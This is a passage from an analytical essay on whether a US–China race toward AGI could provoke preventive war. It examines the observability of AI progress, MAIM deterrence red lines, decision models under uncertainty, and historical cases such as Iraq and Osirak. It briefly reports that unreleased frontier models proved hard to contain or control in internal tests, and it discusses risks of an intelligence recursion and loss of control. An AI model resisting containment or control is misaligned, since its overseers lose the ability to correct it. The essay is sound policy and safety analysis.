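Shared progress, like easy copying, reassures the state that is behind but gives the leader a reason to strike before its advantage disappears. A leader with seven months of superiority might decide to attack during that time.

However, if AI takes years to change an army, the leading state cannot build new forces before its lead runs out, and it would have to attack with much the same weapons it had before. Rapid copying restrains only the state that is behind, but slow adoption restrains the leader too. The exception is a weapon made mostly of software. A state with a brief lead in hacking might be tempted to cripple its rival's AI laboratories while it could.

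A rival that expected to catch up within a year might still fear what would happen during that year. Weisiger's doubts about what AGI could achieve are a better response to this fear than the assurance that everyone will have it eventually, because a less capable AGI would give both states less to fight over.

### What to measure

Researchers could test whether the gap widens as AI takes over research. They would need to compare the best American and Chinese models on private tests that stay the same from year to year, and track the share of research that AI leads in each country. Measuring the lag in months would not be enough, because it can stay constant while the difference in ability grows. American chip restrictions complicate the comparison, because they could widen the gap in 2027 even if automation had no effect. Comparing American companies with one another would help. If those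 that had automated most of their research pulled away from others with similar computing power, automation would be the more likely cause.

The other measurement is how long a new model takes to change what armed forces can do. Researchers could record when a model came out, when a military unit began to use it, and when a measurable result changed, such as the number of drones a factory delivered each month or the share of aircraft ready to fly. Governments keep much of this secret, but budgets, contracts and satellite pictures of factories reveal some of it. If the delay stayed at several years, even a nine-month lead in models would give a rival little reason to attack. If the delay became shorter than the lead, the leader could gain a military advantage from its models before anyone else caught up.

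## Is there a moment that would trigger an attack?

A government that expected its rival's lead in AI to become decisive would still have to choose when to attack, which sceptics of preventive war think would be very hard. A nuclear programme passes through stages that outsiders can recognise, but AI development mostly doesn't, so a leader could be frightened for years without ever having a reason to strike in a particular month.

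### What a nuclear programme lets outsiders see

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can weigh both. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, as roughly enough for one weapon. This let analysts estimate how many bombs Iran could make from its 2025 uranium stockpile.

Making this material takes reactors or halls full of centrifuges, which are hard to hide for long. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, but Western intelligence services found it, and their governments exposed it in 2009. A nuclear test is even harder to hide. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet test within days in 1949. North Korea's first test, in 2006, was small for a nuclear explosion, but seismometers around the world recorded it.

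Outsiders can still miss a nuclear program's progress. South Africa built six bombs without a confirmed test. Tests have also never triggered an attack. Israel bombed the Iraqi and Syrian reactors before either began operating, and nobody bombed China, Pakistan or North Korea in response to their weapons tests. Visible stages matter mainly because they give an attacker a deadline. Israel's government said it timed the 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor partly because the reactor would soon contain nuclear fuel, and bombing it after that could spread radioactivity over Baghdad.

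### Why AGI has no equivalent

Governments might not agree on what they were watching for. Contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues each chose their own definition of AGI, and their forecasts were far apart. Sarah Kreps thought full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected a purely digital version by the end of 2027. Progress since then has made the longer forecast look much less likely, but officials in Washington and Beijing could disagree just as widely about whether AGI had already arrived.

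AI's abilities are also uneven. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and to arrive at different times in different fields. A model might find software flaws better than any person but be bad at planning a naval campaign. A rival would not know which ability to treat as the dangerous one.

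Software is much easier to move than uranium. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Its abilities may also improve after the large training run that a satellite might hope to spot. David Abecassis points out in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers can add a great deal later, through further training and through software that lets a model act on its own. He adds that they often can't predict how good their own models will be. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence.)

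Finally, civilian and military AI are hard to distinguish. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter in Kreps and colleagues, say this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. A technology is in the dead zone if its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and it is so widely used that inspectors could not check it without learning other secrets. Nuclear technology is outside the zone because inspecting a power station reveals little about a country's army. To check an AI model, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, training data and how the state plans to use it, which could expose both military weaknesses and commercial secrets. Even a government with nothing to hide would therefore have good reasons to keep inspectors out, so its rival could learn little from the refusal.

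### Why a leader could keep waiting

Suppose a leader's advisers recommend bombing a rival's AI laboratories this month. If AI is improving in small steps, the leader will usually lose little by waiting a month, and the delay might bring better intelligence about the rival, a negotiated limit or a domestic model that closes the gap. The same reasoning will apply the next month, so the leader can usually keep delaying.

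The model releases of 2026 show how this might have looked from Beijing. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. In July, China's Kimi K3 almost caught up with Fable 5 on general tests, though not at hacking. By mid-November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had advanced the state of the art again. None of these releases would have justified risking a nuclear war. A Chinese official who had wanted to attack in April would have seen much of the gap close by July without an attack.

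But waiting is only sensible while the risk of waiting too long stays low. The alarmed leader in the earlier example expected an open attack to avert a loss of 40 and cause a loss of 12, for a net gain of 28. Let *h* be the chance that stopping the rival becomes impossible during the next month, and *s* the chance that the leader learns in that month that no attack is needed, which saves the 12. Waiting a month is better if

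(1 − *h*) × (28 + 12*s*) > 28.

If *h* is 1 percent, waiting is worthwhile as long as *s* is above about 2.4 percent. If *h* is 10 percent, *s* has to be above 26 percent. If *h* is 30 percent, waiting is not worthwhile even if the leader is certain to learn the truth within the month. A visible threshold is dangerous because it can raise a leader's estimate of *h* overnight. Without one, the leader may keep postponing the attack, although a risk of 1 percent a month adds up to about 11 percent over a year.

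### What a rival could watch instead

One objection is that governments don't need an equivalent of a nuclear test, because they can watch for indirect signs. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that training the best models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too big and too hot to put underground easily. Satellites can see these data centres, and analysts can estimate how much electricity they use.

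Such signs show how much computing power a country has, but not how it uses it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is building a national cloud service. Analysts could also miss a real advance that needed few chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than its American competitors, and senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

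Even a fairly good warning sign would produce mostly false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 large AI projects are bids for superintelligence, and a sign appears in 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the harmless ones. It would flag 18 dangerous projects and 98 harmless ones, so a leader who bombed every flagged project would hit a harmless one more than five times out of six.

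Secrecy can be a sign too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so. If American laboratories suddenly stopped releasing models, Chinese analysts might draw a similar conclusion. But companies also keep secrets from their competitors, so silence would be weaker evidence today than it was in 1942.

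Stolen internal results would be much better evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax, so a capable intelligence service might know a model's test scores almost as soon as its developers did. But Delaney warns that spying on a technology is easier than predicting its effects. A spy could report that a model had doubled its score on a hacking test, and the leader would still have to guess whether the model could disable an early-warning radar. This reply is convincing for now, but it would be much less so if the spy stole a working plan for an attack, or a record of the model breaking into a copy of the leader's own military network.

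A second objection is that the lack of a clear threshold might lead to an earlier attack, because a government that can't tell when the danger will arrive may decide not to risk being late. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical point before superintelligence arrives. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side fears that the other will attack on mere suspicion, and so considers attacking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could plausibly cause early or mistaken escalation. They think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

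Sceptics can reply that poor intelligence makes an attack both harder to time and less likely to succeed. A government that doesn't know how far a project has got probably doesn't know where all the copies of the model are either. Mazarr doubts that intelligence on a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. This argument depends on leaders noticing how little they know, and their historical record on that is mixed.

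Preventive wars have also begun without any single technical event. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's gradually growing power, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 based on estimates of Iraqi weapons that turned out to be wrong. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 after an American oil embargo left its navy running down its oil reserves. Mueller, in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they expected to lose the AI race decisively.

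The sceptics' best answer is that leaders in 1914 and 1941 could estimate their deadline, which depended on Russia's growing army in 1914 and Japan's shrinking fuel stocks in 1941. American leaders had no such deadline when they invaded Iraq in 2003, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so a mistake seemed tolerable. These cases show that war doesn't require a technical threshold, but they give less reason to expect a leader to attack a nuclear power without either a threshold or a deadline.

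### The argument over MAIM's red lines

The lack of a threshold is also a problem for supporters of MAIM, because states cannot deter a bid for superintelligence that they cannot recognise. Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the red line, the act that would provoke an attack. The rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, outsiders must be able to monitor the line, and the deterring state must be able to communicate it clearly.

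The main red line Hendrycks proposes is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. Abecassis objects that this leaves almost no margin for error, since a superintelligence might follow before anyone could respond. A developer could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude already led about a quarter of the company's research in August 2026. Waiting until AI leads all of a company's research might be too late, but a threshold of 50 percent would be arbitrary, and China could not measure either from outside.

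Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage is meant to persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI argues that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations that it needs the inspections to detect. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that under nuclear deterrence a government can usually see missiles coming, but that nothing in AI development is as unmistakable as a nuclear strike.

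Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. Delaney similarly points out that nobody has specified exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but the possibility still restrains Russia.

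These examples show that a line can be vague, but in both the act is easy to see. A national blackout is obvious and a fighter jet shows up on radar, whereas a recursion could happen inside a data centre that looked the same as the week before. Precise lines also have a drawback, because, as Mueller warns, an opponent who knows exactly where a line is can safely go right up to it.

For a threat to work, its targets also have to understand it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. A company or government that has never taken the idea seriously will not hold back because of it.

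Critics of MAIM often conclude that it would be both ineffective and dangerous. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, for example, doubted that the threat was credible but also feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Both could be true at different times, but a threat's lack of credibility is not evidence of a hair trigger. Suppose a state is considering a secret recursion, its rival would have a 30 percent chance of noticing, and the rival would attack in a third of the cases it noticed. The state then faces a 10 percent chance of attack and may well go ahead. Deterrence would have failed, but there would still be a 90 percent chance of no attack.

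Better monitoring therefore has mixed effects. If the rival's chance of noticing a violation rose to 90 percent, the chance of attack after a violation would rise to 30 percent. That risk might deter the project and make everyone safer, but if it didn't, war would be more likely. Monitoring would help more reliably by reducing false alarms, because attacks prompted by them would have no benefit.

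### Mythos Preview and the unreleased models

Mythos Preview is probably the closest thing yet to a public sign that an important ability had arrived. Anthropic said it restricted the model because of a leap in hacking ability, one of the abilities that worry military planners most. Anthropic also gave up sales by keeping the model off the market, which is better evidence of the leap than a boast would be.

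Mythos Preview was a smaller jump than a nuclear test would have been. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. No state openly attacked Anthropic's data centres in response. This mildly supports the sceptics, but it was an easy test of their theory because few people thought the model could disarm a nuclear power.

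In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. In 2025, Vaynman and Volpe had assumed that commercial pressure would keep breakthroughs fairly public. If companies stop selling their best models, that assumption will fail, and rivals won't be able to use releases to estimate how far behind they are.

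More secrecy would make it even harder to identify a moment to strike, which supports the sceptics' inference. But the sceptics also expect that seeing progress in small steps will reassure a worried rival. A government that suspected a hidden leap could no longer conclude from the latest public model that it had time, so its estimate of *h* might rise without any event. The Axios story suggests that employees would leak some of the truth, and alarming fragments of information could be worse for stability than full secrecy or full disclosure.

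Mazarr concedes that "a single, profound threshold" could change his assessment. An intelligence explosion might be such a threshold, but only if it were as evident to outsiders as Rendall and colleagues suppose. An explosion hidden from outsiders could not trigger an attack until its results appeared.

### Signs that governments could agree on

Some AI companies already set thresholds for their own models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces this practice to the 2024 Seoul summit, where 16 AI developers signed safety commitments. Companies have since published frameworks that define dangerous capabilities and the precautions each should trigger, such as tighter security or a pause in deployment. But these frameworks are promises, and a foreign government cannot easily check whether companies keep them.

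Researchers are divided on whether red lines would work even for the companies. One person interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explained that the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the intelligence explosion that people actually fear. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Governments would probably have to accept a few crude measures that they could check, and combine them:

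- **Concentrated computing power.** Abecassis suggests drawing lines much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the number of chips in one place. Inspectors could count chips without seeing a model's code. More efficient methods would gradually make any fixed limit less meaningful, so governments would have to revise it.
- **Results on agreed tests.** Both countries could run the same private tests of hacking or of AI research ability and exchange only the scores. Each would still have to trust that the other had tested its best model.
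- **Use of AI inside laboratories.** Companies could report when they start using a model much stronger than their public ones, and how much research AI does without human direction. This would be closest to the real danger but the hardest to verify.
- **Marks on military systems.** Vaynman and Volpe propose separate hardware or digital watermarks for military AI. Early space rockets and long-range missiles looked much alike, but by the 1970s the superpowers kept missiles in hardened underground silos and launched satellites from open pads. Their reasons were practical, but the result was a difference that anyone with a satellite could see.

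The response a threshold triggers matters as much as where the threshold is set. If governments agreed that a certain result justified an attack, they would create the trigger for an attack that AI has so far lacked. They could instead agree that the result obliges a state to notify its rival and admit inspectors, which would give a frightened leader an alternative to attacking. But a refusal to comply would then be the clearest warning sign, so governments should choose measures that an innocent state could safely accept.

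## Does uncertainty about AGI restrain leaders or alarm them?

A leader who knew exactly how far a rival's AI had advanced could still be unsure how valuable AGI would be and whether its owner could control it. People who think preventive war is unlikely expect these doubts to make leaders cautious, while those who fear such a war expect leaders to assume the worst.

Uncertainty both slowed and hastened work on the atomic bomb. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. While a bomb seemed speculative, scientists in several countries kept publishing important results about nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it greatly increased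 spending. But uncertainty about Germany's progress made people hurry. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

A government may hold back if it doubts that a weapon is possible, but rush to build one if it doubts its lead over rivals. Leaders thinking about AGI have both doubts.

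### Why an uncertain leader might wait

An attack would bring immediate losses in order to remove a danger that is still speculative. Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war, is suspicious of the excitement about AGI. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), he complains that definitions of AGI are "all over the map", from software that does economically useful thinking to a new form of superhuman life. A president would want to know which of these a rival was building before risking the loss of a city to stop it.

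The rival might also build a powerful AGI and be unable to control it. This makes conquest by the rival less likely, because a government cannot count on winning a war if its AGI may ignore orders. But doubt about control discourages a preventive attack only if a leader expects the damage to fall mainly on the rival. A leader who expects a global disaster has another reason to stop the rival's project, but also a reason to offer to stop a similar project at home.

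The best reason to wait is that the leader may learn whether the danger is real. Some invented figures show how valuable this could be. Suppose a strike would cause the leader a loss of 12, as in the earlier attack inequality. There is a 20 percent chance that the rival's AGI is a real danger, which would mean a loss of 100. A strike now would remove 80 percent of that loss, so it would avert an expected loss of 0.2 × 80, or 16, for a net gain of 4. If the only choice were to strike now or never, this leader should strike.

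Now suppose the leader can wait and find out whether the danger is real. By then the rival will have had time to copy its models and protect its data centres, so a strike would remove only 50 percent of the loss. But the leader will strike only if it is necessary. Waiting is therefore worth

0.2 × (50 − 12) = 7.6,

which is nearly twice the value of striking now. The leader gives up an expected 6 because the later strike is less effective, but saves an expected 9.6 by not attacking a harmless project.

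In this example, waiting stops being the better choice if a later strike would remove less than 32 percent of the loss. It also stops being better if the leader initially puts the chance of danger above about 29 percent, even if a later strike would still be 50 percent effective. The leader must also be able to learn the truth, so waiting loses its advantage if spies would miss a real danger 47 percent of the time or more.

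Uncertainty restrains a leader only as long as the leader can wait and still be able to act later. The belief that a strike must come now or never is especially dangerous, and a leader could hold it while thinking that AGI will probably disappoint. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a related result by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, who modelled a strong state watching a weaker one try to build a new weapon. The estimated time until the weapon was finished predicted preventive war better than the fact that the weaker state was building it.

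Leaders sometimes act on very uncertain intelligence when they fear losing their chance. In 2011, President Obama's advisers put the odds that Osama bin Laden was living in a house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at anywhere from under 50 percent to 95 percent. Obama thought the odds were about even and ordered the raid, partly because he worried that the secret would leak. Pakistan had nuclear weapons and had not given permission. But it was an American partner, and the raid did not threaten its power, so Obama risked much less than he would have by bombing a Chinese data centre.

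### Worst-case reasoning and Iraq

The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 is the best modern example of uncertainty contributing to a preventive war. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials in the George W. Bush administration became much less willing to accept small risks of disaster. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney argued that if there was a one percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. In October 2002, Bush said that the country could not wait for final proof about Iraq, because it might come "in the form of a mushroom cloud".

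In the example above, a strike against a danger with a one percent chance of being real would avert an expected loss of 0.8 but cause a loss of 12. If the leader treats the danger as certain, the same strike seems to avert a loss of 80. Under this rule, better evidence barely matters unless it can rule out the danger entirely.

American intelligence agencies judged in 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. United Nations inspectors returned that November, found no stockpiles and wanted more time, but the United States invaded in March 2003. American-led investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of banned weapons. They also found that Saddam Hussein had left it unclear whether Iraq had such weapons, partly to deter Iran.

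The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman includes Iraq among several cases in which officials misjudged uncertainty. In *War and Chance*, he argues that the most important judgements in international politics tend to be the most subjective, and that no known method can reliably predict wars. An estimate of how AGI will affect the balance of power would have the same problem, with even less past experience to draw on.

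The Iraq war is a serious problem for the view that leaders will wait when waiting is valuable. American leaders invaded even though inspectors were learning more every week. Iraq was poor, weak and under sanctions, so waiting a few more months would probably have done the United States little harm, apart from the expense of keeping an army in the Gulf.

But the same administration chose talks with North Korea, which was probably much closer to a bomb than Iraq was. North Korea had expelled international inspectors in December 2002 and announced the next month that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It could also devastate Seoul with artillery. Officials had reasoned from the worst case about Iraq, where they expected a fairly easy war, and were more patient with a country that could do terrible damage in return.

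China could do far more damage than North Korea. A leader who treated every one percent chance as a certainty would also have to assume that bombing China would start a nuclear war, so worst-case reasoning would give no clear answer. It favors attacking only if the leader applies it to the rival's AGI but not to the attack itself. American officials made roughly that mistake about the aftermath of invading Iraq.

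### Secret programmes and suspicion

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) use the invasion of Iraq to illustrate a theory of preventive war. They point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which governments choose to make. Earlier theories often treated these shifts as something that happens to states, like economic growth. If a rival can see such an investment perfectly, its threat to attack before the weapon is ready deters the investment, and there is no war.

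If rivals might not notice the investment, a government may be tempted to build the weapon secretly and reveal it only when it is too late for them to stop it. The rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that was not building the weapon. A convincing threat of war deters most states from arming, so many of the states that still look suspicious are innocent.

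Much of this applies to AI, because outsiders can't see what happens inside a data centre. But the theory also depends on how destructive a war would be, and a war between nuclear powers would be vastly more destructive than the invasion of Iraq seemed likely to be. Another difference makes the theory more worrying for AI. A government can give up a secret bomb programme without giving up much else, whereas a country that stopped developing AI would lose the fortune its companies expect to make from better models. It would therefore be hard to persuade a country to stop by threatening to attack it, and its rivals would always have grounds for suspicion.

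Bas and Schub argue in *Peaceful Uncertainty* that uncertainty makes war less likely, but they mean a different kind of uncertainty from Debs and Monteiro. In Bas and Schub's theory, states can see that power has shifted but don't know whether the change will last, whereas in Debs and Monteiro's, they can't tell whether a rival is secretly causing a shift. Progress in publicly available models looks more like the situation Bas and Schub describe. If American companies keep their best models to themselves, China's position will look more like the one Debs and Monteiro describe.

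### Would better information calm them?

In her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the "pre-AGI zone", when states expect a transformation but know little about one another's abilities, intentions or limits. She draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. The dilemma is worst when states cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Her example is 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while still learning what nuclear weapons meant.

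Kreps therefore suggests that reaching AGI quickly could be safer than spending years in this zone. She thinks AGI could also help governments prevent crises, for example by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or what damage sanctions would do at home. If several states used similar simulations, they might at least agree about which moves were likely to lead to war.

Her argument depends on governments being able to see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, though not the models' code. She admits that states have reasons to cheat, since a state that hides its progress may gain an advantage over one that doesn't. She also accepts that leaders might trust a simulation that was wrong, and that small errors could build up over a chain of decisions. A model whose results were biased toward what each government wanted to hear would do more harm than good.

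Shortening the dangerous period reduces the total risk of war only if the annual risk doesn't rise too much. If ten years in the pre-AGI zone carried a 2 percent risk of war each year, the total risk would be about 18 percent. Cutting the period to three years at the same annual risk would reduce the total to about 6 percent. But if faster progress raised the annual risk to 8 percent, the three-year total would be about 22 percent, higher than the original ten-year total. Kreps may be right about a fast race that everyone can watch, but companies are withholding their strongest models, so a fast race in partial secrecy now looks more likely.

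Emery-Xu and colleagues show that even accurate information can make a race more dangerous. In their model, two states compete to build a powerful military technology. Each starts with some research capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. The state that performs better is more likely to win, and the model's "decisiveness" is how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. The winner then uses the technology, which either works or causes a disaster that harms both states equally. Each state would most like to win safely, and would rather lose to a rival whose technology works than suffer a disaster. How much it minds losing depends on the enmity between them.

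In the model, states may know nothing about either side's capability, know only their own, or know both. Knowing nothing is never more dangerous than knowing only one's own capability, because a state that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind has little reason to take risks with safety. If states learn both capabilities, they compete less when the gap is wide, but both cut corners on safety when it is narrow. The second effect outweighs the first only when the race is highly decisive.

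In the extreme case, where the better performer always wins, the leader's chance of avoiding disaster is the gap in capability divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.45 gives the leader a 50 percent chance. If the gap shrinks to 0.09, the chance falls to 10 percent. The figures have no real-world units, but they show how badly rivals might behave if they thought a tiny lead would decide the winner.

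This model is about accidents, and neither state can attack the other, so it is of limited use for understanding preventive war. In the model, a state that learns it is far behind can only accept defeat, but a real state in that position might be the one most tempted to bomb its rival. Information about who is ahead could therefore raise the risk of war even if it lowers the risk of an accident.

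The American "missile gap" is a reassuring case. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning them out like sausages. By 1961 the United States had learned that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, compared with 40 of its own. American leaders had assumed something close to the worst, but they responded by building missiles rather than attacking, and had built more than a thousand by 1965. They already had a large force of nuclear bombers, so they could tolerate being wrong about missiles for a while.

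### What leaders appear to believe

American leaders talk about AI as a race that somebody will win. Besides his slogan about winning AI, Trump has said, "We are leading China, and all others" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by describing a race for global dominance and says the winner will gain economic and military benefits. The attitude isn't confined to one party. In *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of technology companies, describes the government under both Biden and Trump as the "chief enabler" of American companies in the race to AGI.

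But leaders can want to win the AGI race without believing that coming second would ruin their country. In August 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "doomer" predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong, because the leading models were converging in performance. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump said that reining in AI required only a smart president, according to press reports cited by Rendall and colleagues. Both men spoke as if they considered AI valuable and manageable.

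Chinese leaders emphasise using and controlling AI, and do not seem to be staking everything on building a superintelligence first. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for AI development to be strongly oriented towards applications, for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, and for self-reliance in chips and software. That August the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan to put AI agents and smart devices into wide use across the economy, with a target of more than 70 percent adoption by 2027.

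Rendall and colleagues conclude that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story that China is racing was constructed almost entirely by people associated with the United States. China's position may be changing, however. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, described AGI as a step on the way to artificial superintelligence. Wu is not a government leader, but Chinese officials presumably listen to him.

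The heads of American AI laboratories have given governments two warnings that are hard to reconcile. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for limits on chip sales to China, partly because a temporary American lead might become a lasting one. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the Americans consider the technology extremely dangerous and intend to use it to get permanently ahead. These executives also have money at stake. Rendall and colleagues compare the industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with private information exaggerated foreign threats for their own benefit.

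### Where the money and the soldiers go

Spending is better evidence of what leaders believe than slogans are. For 2026 the Pentagon requested about $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, and in 2025 it gave four leading AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. These sums are large but much smaller than the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that the biggest American technology companies were spending on data centres, mostly for commercial reasons. In November 2025 Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in scientific research. The order compared the programme's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project but provided no new money.

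Trade policy mostly supports the same conclusion. The Trump administration has repeatedly loosened controls on chips, and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that its survival depended on beating China to AGI would hardly sell it chips that could help it catch up. The new American restrictions of late 2026 on overseas data centres suggest more concern, but they are far from preparations for war. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, which suggests that Beijing regarded their knowledge as a strategic asset.

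Both armed forces are buying drones and using AI to analyse intelligence, but this shows only that they expect AI to be useful in war. There is no public evidence that either has prepared a campaign to stop the other from building AGI. Such evidence might take decades to appear, as it did with the American plans against China's nuclear programme in the 1960s. So although the public record is a good guide to what governments consider worth paying for, it reveals little about their secret military plans.

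Both governments seem to expect AI to bring great wealth and military strength, but neither acts as though a rival's AGI would soon end its independence. This supports the sceptics for now, but it also means that the current safety depends partly on leaders not believing what many AI researchers tell them.

### The risk of convincing them

If AGI could transform the balance of power, people who understand this would normally want to tell their governments. But telling them might make preventive war more likely. In the example of the uncertain leader, raising the estimated chance of danger from 20 to 30 percent was enough to make an immediate strike better than waiting. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that complacency about superintelligence may lower the risk of war but lead states to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI.

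*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a crisis exercise that RAND ran six times to test how Americans might react. The players first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company had announced passing a threshold it considered AGI and asked for government support. Players who thought the first state with AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response, even at some risk to stability between the two countries. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

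The players were advising an imaginary president and nobody would suffer if they were wrong, so the exercise is weak evidence of how often real leaders would choose force. "Aggressive" also covered much more than military attack. Still, the difference between the two groups is useful. A leader who is told that AGI will bring mastery over every rival has a reason to stop a rival from getting it, whereas a warning that nobody yet knows how to control such a system gives both countries a reason to slow down. That warning could also make a rival's refusal to slow down more frightening.

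Keeping leaders ignorant of AGI's power would be a poor solution, because they would probably learn about it eventually, perhaps from a sudden demonstration during a crisis, when they had only military plans. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, urge the United States to plan for a geopolitical crisis caused by AI, noting that events such as the September 11 attacks and Russia's invasion of Ukraine overturned presidents' priorities. Such planning can make an attack less likely if it gives a frightened president an alternative. People who warn governments about AGI should therefore explain the limits of their knowledge and the alternatives to force as clearly as they explain the danger.

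### Signs of a change

The first sign of worst-case thinking might be that leaders stop asking their intelligence services how likely a rival is to get a decisive advantage, and start asking whether they can rule it out. A low estimate can reassure a leader, but the services will almost never be able to rule the possibility out. It would be more worrying if officials began to bypass analysts who expressed doubt. In 2002 a Pentagon policy office produced its own assessments of Iraq's links with al-Qaeda, which went further than those of the intelligence agencies.

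If American or Chinese officials began to say that a rival's programme would be beyond reach by a certain month, that would matter more than further boasts about winning, because they would be describing a situation in which waiting loses its value. It would matter even more if they also said that retaliation would be mild or that defences could stop it.

Actions that require sacrifice would be stronger evidence. A government might ban profitable chip exports, put its leading researchers under military secrecy or pour money into a crash programme at the expense of ordinary uses of AI, but any of these could simply mean that it had decided to race harder. Preparations for an attack might instead include exercises against mock data centres, lists of a rival's power supplies and cooling systems, and legal opinions that treated training a model as an armed threat. A government that made such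 preparations while rejecting offers of inspection that would tell it more would no longer be acting as if it wanted to wait and learn.

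## Do trade and shared supply chains make war too costly?

Even a leader who expected a rival's AGI to be ruinous would have to consider how an attack would affect their own economy. The United States and China traded about $415 billion in goods in 2025, and a war would end most of that trade. Sceptics see this as a reason to expect peace, but political scientists disagree about how trade prevents war and whether it does much to restrain countries like these two.

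### How trade might restrain a leader

The simplest argument is that war destroys the gains from trade. Factories lose their customers and suppliers, so a leader who wants a rich country has a reason not to fight.

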